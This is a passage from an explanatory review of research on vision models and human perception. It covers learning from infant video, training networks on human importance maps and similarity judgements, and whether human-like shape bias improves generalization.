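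In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested what vision-language models can learn from BabyView without earlier training on other data. They trained a contrastive model, which matches images with text as CLIP does, and a generative model, which learns to produce the text. For BabyView, the text was a transcript of the speech in the recordings. They also trained the same models on other datasets of roughly the same size, then tested them on words and grammar with questions where guessing would score 50%.

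| Training data | Contrastive model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| Captioned photographs, 75% of captions mismatched | 61.2% | 50.9% |
| Captioned photographs, all captions mismatched | 48.8% | 49.4% |

The models trained on BabyView scored close to chance, while four ready-made models trained on web-scale data scored between 78.8% and 93.4%. The number of examples can't fully explain the gap, because models trained on a similarly sized dataset of captioned photographs did much better. The speech around an infant often has little to do with what the camera shows. Lin and colleagues measured this by using a CLIP model to compare real image-text pairs with randomly shuffled ones. On a scale where 0 means no difference, BabyView scored 0.012 and the captioned photographs 0.916.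 Deliberately mismatching the captions lowered the models' test scores, which is good evidence that poor matches are one cause of the BabyView models' low scores.

A model can learn something from such speech. CVCL, a CLIP-style model trained on 61 hours of video from one SAYCam child, learned to associate words with objects, though it is unclear how general this ability is.

The models also learned less from the images themselves, which poorly matched speech doesn't explain. On a set of object-recognition tests, an image network trained on BabyView scored 50.9%, compared with 66.4% for one trained on the captioned photographs and 76.3% for the ready-made DINOv2. Several of these tests use web photographs, which favors networks trained on similar pictures. The scores measure accuracy, so a network trained on infant video could score lower and still rely more on shape.

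Infants do learn from this kind of experience, but a recording captures only part of it. Lin and colleagues suggest that models may need to use gaze and pointing to work out what people are talking about, connect speech with events in the recent past or near future, and learn from the effects of actions. A network trained on the video also receives only the views the infant happened to choose.

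## Can human judgements correct a network's strategy?

Another way to make a network's strategy more human is to add people's judgements to its training on web photographs. Some networks trained this way respond to much the same parts of a picture as people do, others group objects more as people do, and many also become more accurate. It is less certain that they reach their answers the way people do, or that a more human strategy is always better.

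### Training on human importance maps

Fel and colleagues built the neural harmonizer, a training method that penalises a network when its importance maps differ from people's. The human maps come from the ClickMe game, and the network's maps are its gradients. The error measure has three parts:

total error = naming error + λ₁ × map error + λ₂ × sum of squared weights

The naming error is the usual one for classification, and the last term, which discourages large weights, is also common in ordinary training. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count. The new part is the map error:

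map error = sum over scales *i* of ‖ *z*(*P*ᵢ(*g*))⁺ − *z*(*P*ᵢ(*φ*))⁺ ‖

*g* is the network's map and *φ* is the human map of the same photograph. *P*₁ leaves a map at full size, and each later *P*ᵢ gives a blurred, smaller copy of the one before, so the comparison covers both fine detail and general location. The function *z* rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that gradients and clicks are comparable. The ⁺ sign replaces negative values with zero, leaving only regions of above-average importance. The double bars stand for ordinary distance, the square root of the summed squared differences.

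Suppose a photograph of a dog has only four regions (face, ears, body and background) and there is only one scale. People click on the regions 9, 5, 1 and 1 times. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is 3.32, so the rescaled map is 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Negative values are then set to zero, which leaves 1.51, 0.30, 0 and 0. If the network's gradients are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the same steps give 0, 0, 1.51 and 0.30. The distance between the two maps is 2.17. It would be zero if the gradients were proportional to the clicks, however small the gradients were.

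The team trained VGG-16, ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer on ImageNet in this way. Many of the photographs had no ClickMe map, so the training program left out the map error for those. Training took about a day on eight cores of Google's specialised chips. The team tested the networks on other photographs.

The vision transformer's match with people's maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by about four points. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 improved similarly. EfficientNet-B0's maps also became much more like people's, but it gained very little accuracy. Networks trained with the harmonizer were also both accurate and a good match to the Clicktionary maps. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 reached only their published accuracy when trained by the same recipe without the human maps, so the recipe alone doesn't explain their gains.

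On their own, these results are weak evidence that the networks use a human strategy, because the training directly reduces the kind of mismatch that the test measures. Tests that the networks were not trained for are more informative.

One such test is to decide whether a partly visible picture contains an animal. As more of the picture appeared, the accuracy of harmonized networks, especially the vision transformer, rose in a more humanlike way, although their training did not involve hidden parts. This suggests that they use the regions their maps highlight. It is weaker evidence about how they combine information from those regions, because people had chosen the visible regions, and a network trained to rely on such regions should do well with them.

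Harmonized networks have also been tested on how well they predict brain activity. In the 2023 study by Linsley and colleagues, the six harmonized networks, which were trained with human maps, predicted the responses of neurons in inferotemporal cortex significantly better than the best of the 135 other networks in all three sets of recordings. A harmonized transformer called MaxViT was also generally reliable at predicting which parts of a photograph would excite the neurons most. The improvement may be partly specific to faces, which both the recorded brain regions and the ClickMe maps favour.

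### Spreading a few judgements over many images

Similarity judgements show which things people group together, which importance maps do not. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, argue that networks capture similarity between closely related things, such as dog breeds, much better than broader relations. For example, people group a dog and a fish as animals even though they look different. Human judgements about such relations are expensive to collect, so the team used a limited set to train a teacher model, which then produced judgements for a much larger set of images.

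The human data came from a larger version of the odd-one-out task that an earlier study had used to compare models with people. It contained 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, with one picture for each object. The teacher was SigLIP, a large model trained on images and text. The researchers left SigLIP's weights alone and fitted an adjustment to its output:

*x*′ = *Wx* + *b*

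Here *x* is the list of numbers that SigLIP produces for a picture, and *W* and *b* are the values that make the adjusted lists agree best with people's choices. A penalty keeps *W* close to a simple rescaling, so pictures with similar lists before the adjustment still have similar lists afterwards. The penalty matters because cruder adjustments can make a model worse at other tasks, as *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) explains in its account of an earlier method by members of the same team.

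People often disagree about the odd one out, so the researchers fitted the teacher to an estimate of how likely people were to give each answer. If *s*₁₂ is the similarity of pictures 1 and 2, the model's own probability that they are the most similar pair is

probability = e^(*s*₁₂/τ) / (e^(*s*₁₂/τ) + e^(*s*₁₃/τ) + e^(*s*₂₃/τ))

The number τ sets how strongly the model favours the closest pair. For example, the similarities might be 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.3 for cat and candelabra, and 0.2 for dog and candelabra. With τ = 0.25, the candelabra then has an 82% probability of being the odd one out, the dog 11% and the cat 7%.

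Muttenthaler and colleagues then ran the ImageNet photographs through the teacher, sorted them into clusters and drew 10 million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. Larger numbers of sets brought no further benefit. Finally, they trained existing models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities:

total error = mismatch between teacher's and student's probabilities + λ × squared change in the student's weights

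The second term keeps the student close to its original state so that it retains what it learned earlier. The students had learned from different tasks, including naming categories, writing captions and self-supervised training. All of them matched human choices more often on the original odd-one-out data, with relative gains of 21% to 74%.

For a more detailed test, the team asked 473 people to judge three new kinds of picture sets. The table shows the range of accuracy across models. Guessing would give 33%.

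| What the sets test | Before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad relations between very different things | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundaries between categories | 70.4% to 93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The gains were largest for broad relations, where a vision transformer trained on category labels had done barely better than chance. The models can score above the agreement among people because the test compares them with the majority answer, which individuals sometimes disagree with. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. For broad relations, its correlation with the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

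Before the extra training, for example, the vision transformer treated lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Afterwards, it treated them as similar to other animals. Surface appearance therefore seems to affect the model's groupings less, but this doesn't show which parts of a lizard it uses to recognise one.

The students also became more accurate at several tasks. With only one labelled example of each category to learn from, they improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose by a factor of 2.7. All the models improved on BREEDS, a test in which the training and test pictures show different subtypes of the same categories. They also improved by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong.

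The source of these gains is hard to identify. The teacher is a strong model trained on web data, so a student could learn other useful things from it besides how humans judge similarity. In one check, the team compared a student with a model that lacked the human alignment, using sets of pictures on which the two gave different answers. Every participant agreed more with the aligned student. This is good evidence that the human data changed how the student judges similarity, but it doesn't show how much the data contributed to the student's accuracy.

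### Which tasks gain and which lose

Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, used judgements about how pictures look rather than what kinds of things they show. The judgements came from NIGHTS, a collection of about 20,000 sets of computer-generated pictures. Each set has a reference picture and two variations, which usually show the same sort of thing but differ in pose, layout, shape, colour or number of objects. People chose the variation that looked more like the reference, and the collection includes only sets on which all six to ten raters agreed.

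The training moves the model's lists of numbers for the reference and the chosen picture closer together, and pushes the rejected picture away:

error = max(0, 0.05 − (distance to rejected picture − distance to chosen picture))

Distance here is one minus the similarity. If the chosen picture is at a distance of 0.30 and the rejected one at 0.32, the difference is 0.02 and the error is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. Once the difference reaches 0.05, the error is zero and the model learns nothing more from that set.

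The researchers tuned six models or combinations of models, including CLIP, DINO and DINOv2, and compared each with its original version. They ran the depth and outlining tests only on DINO and DINOv2.

| Task | Comparisons in which the tuned model did better |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 |
| Finding the same item of clothing in other photographs | 18 of 18 |
| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 |
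| Marking out the objects in a scene | 16 of 20 |

These counts somewhat overstate the evidence, because many of the comparisons score the same answers in different ways. Some of the gains were large. In the clothing task, CLIP's first choice was right 8.6% of the time after tuning, up from 4.6%. The improvement in counting is less surprising given that many NIGHTS pictures differ in how many objects they contain.

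The tuned models mostly got worse at naming what is in natural photographs. DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds fell from 95.9% to 89.7%. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that the tuning makes it harder to separate categories that look alike. Two breeds of cat in the same pose may look very similar to people, but a breed classifier has to tell them apart. DINOv2 had improved greatly on pet breeds in the experiment with the teacher model, but that experiment used another kind of judgement. It also gave the model only one labelled picture per breed, so a better general grouping of the animals would help more.

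To test whether extra training of any kind would have helped, Sundaram and colleagues repeated the tuning with three other collections of the same size. Judgements about small distortions, such as blur, and sets built from ImageNet's categories made little difference to counting and clothing search. Odd-one-out judgements about the 1,854 objects worsened performance on both tasks, although judgements from the same project had helped when Muttenthaler and colleagues used them for other tasks and tried to preserve what the models had already learned. Human judgements therefore help when they concern properties that the task needs, but not in general.

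The amount of tuning also matters. Performance on the clothing task rose quickly at first, then declined after about 1,000 training steps, though it stayed above the original level. *Beginning with You* (2025) trains CLIP's image network on NIGHTS before web data, rather than after it as is usual.

### Is a more human network more reliable?

If human strategies protect people from shortcuts, networks with human-like preferences should cope better with unfamiliar pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested this idea in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* They compared 48 networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture, all trained only on ImageNet but with different methods.

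The researchers measured three properties in which networks usually differ from people: shape bias, recognition of photographs containing only coarse or only fine patterns, and the critical band. The critical band is the range of pattern widths that an observer uses to recognise objects, and researchers find it by adding noise of different widths to images. In people, it spans about one octave, meaning that its coarsest patterns are about twice as wide as its finest. The band is considerably wider in networks.

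None of these properties predicted how well the networks did across all the tests. For shape bias, the results depended on the kind of picture:

| Test pictures | Networks with a higher shape bias |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | Less accurate, with no clear exceptions |
| Cartoons, sketches and repainted photographs | Moderately more accurate, apart from adversarially trained networks |
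| Distorted or naturally difficult photographs | No consistent advantage |
| Adversarial examples | Best results at a shape bias of about 0.5, all from adversarially trained networks |

The cow-and-camel calculation predicts the result in the first row, because a network that gives up a predictive cue loses accuracy wherever that cue still works. It also predicts large gains on pictures where the cue fails, but these were much less general. On the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, only networks with a strong texture bias did noticeably better than the rest. But a strong texture bias did not guarantee a better score, since the network with the lowest shape bias, 0.13, scored 10.4% below the best one, which had a shape bias of 0.17.

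Networks that could use fine patterns, in pictures that look mostly like noise to people, were less human in this respect but tended to do better on everything except adversarial examples. But the gains soon levelled off, and the best of these networks recognised an average of only 9% of the pictures from fine patterns alone. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that such patterns may be shortcuts shared by the test sets, although they think this unlikely for tests that differ so much. In a separate comparison, a ResNet-50 with self-supervised training on 100 million more images generally did better than the standard network but had the same shape bias, 0.21.

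These are correlations among available networks, so they can't show what would happen if researchers changed one bias and nothing else. A higher shape bias also doesn't always reduce accuracy, since one version of the developmental diet raised both. The study is strong evidence against treating shape bias as a general measure of reliability. It provides less evidence about importance maps or similarity judgements, which it did not test.

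Human-like organisation may also make a model easier for people to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared large vision models on three kinds of human alignment: visual strategy, broad similarity and fine similarity. Models whose judgements of broad similarity matched people's tended to be more interpretable, but alignment on fine similarity did not show the same pattern. Mistakes could be easier to notice in a more interpretable model, even if it makes just as many.

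### Fields in which other cues are useful

Most comparisons with people have used everyday objects, for which shape is a good guide. Burgert and colleagues extended their experiment, which weakened one cue at a time, to other kinds of image. They trained ResNet-50 on five sets each of everyday photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images. To compare sets with different numbers of categories, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 matched random guessing and 1 matched the network's score on unaltered images.

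Networks for everyday photographs lost the most accuracy when shuffling broke up local shape, as before. Medical networks depended more on colour. Removing it greatly reduced accuracy on most of the medical sets, which included tissue samples, blood cells and skin conditions. Chest X-rays were the exception because they have no colour. Networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than the other two groups did, and they also lost accuracy without colour.

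These differences make sense because fields and residential areas have characteristic surface patterns when seen from above but no fixed outline, and colour can help a doctor to identify a skin condition. Burgert and colleagues cite a warning by other researchers that pushing medical networks towards shape may be counterproductive. Training all networks to prefer shape, as people do when recognising cats and chairs, could stop them from using the evidence that a specialist would rely on.

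But a network's reliance on a cue doesn't prove that the cue is sound. If one hospital had more cancer patients and its tissue samples also came out slightly darker, colour would be a shortcut, like the metal token on the X-rays. The medical and satellite experiments had no human participants, so they can't show whether experts depend on the same cues. For such images, maps or judgements from experts would be a better standard than those from people playing an online game.

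### Matching the map but not the strategy

A network could also satisfy the harmonizer without changing what its answer depends on, because a gradient can miss evidence that has already pushed a score to its limit. Suppose a network calculates its score for "cow" as

score = min(1, *grass*) + 0.1 × *face*

where *grass* and *face* are the strengths of the evidence from each region. In a picture with *grass* = 2 and *face* = 1, the score is 1.1. The grass term is already at its limit, so the gradient map highlights only the face. It would match the map of a person who marked only the face. Yet removing the grass would lower the score by 1, and removing the face would lower it by only 0.1.

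There is no evidence that harmonized networks do exactly this, and their results with partly hidden pictures count against an extreme version of it. But although the vision transformer's gradient maps came closer to people's maps, its attention maps did not.

Even a network that depends on the right region may use it differently from people. A more direct test would change one cue at a time for harmonized networks, such as by placing the same bird on land and on water. If these changes lowered their accuracy less than that of ordinary networks, the human maps would have reduced their reliance on a shortcut, not just made them appear to rely on it less.

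### Cost and coverage

ClickMe took about eight months to cover nearly 200,000 photographs. At that rate, covering the 5.85 billion images of LAION-5B would take roughly 20,000 years. The harmonizer doesn't need a map for every photograph, since the ClickMe collection is about 15% the size of ImageNet's training set. For CLIP's 400 million images, however, the same maps would cover about one in 2,000. Fel and colleagues did not try the harmonizer on CLIP because training such a model is so expensive, and they say it might need more human maps.

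A teacher model avoids most of this cost, but it can pass on its mistakes. Muttenthaler and colleagues' student models organised images much more similarly to one another after training with the same teacher, so an error in the teacher could appear in all of them. On its original task, the teacher matched people's choices 61.7% of the time, close to the possible maximum of 66.7%, but that task covers single objects out of context. The judgements also come from particular groups of people, and Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that judgements of similarity may vary between individuals and cultures. They add that human judgements contain errors and contradictions that a technical system would be better without.
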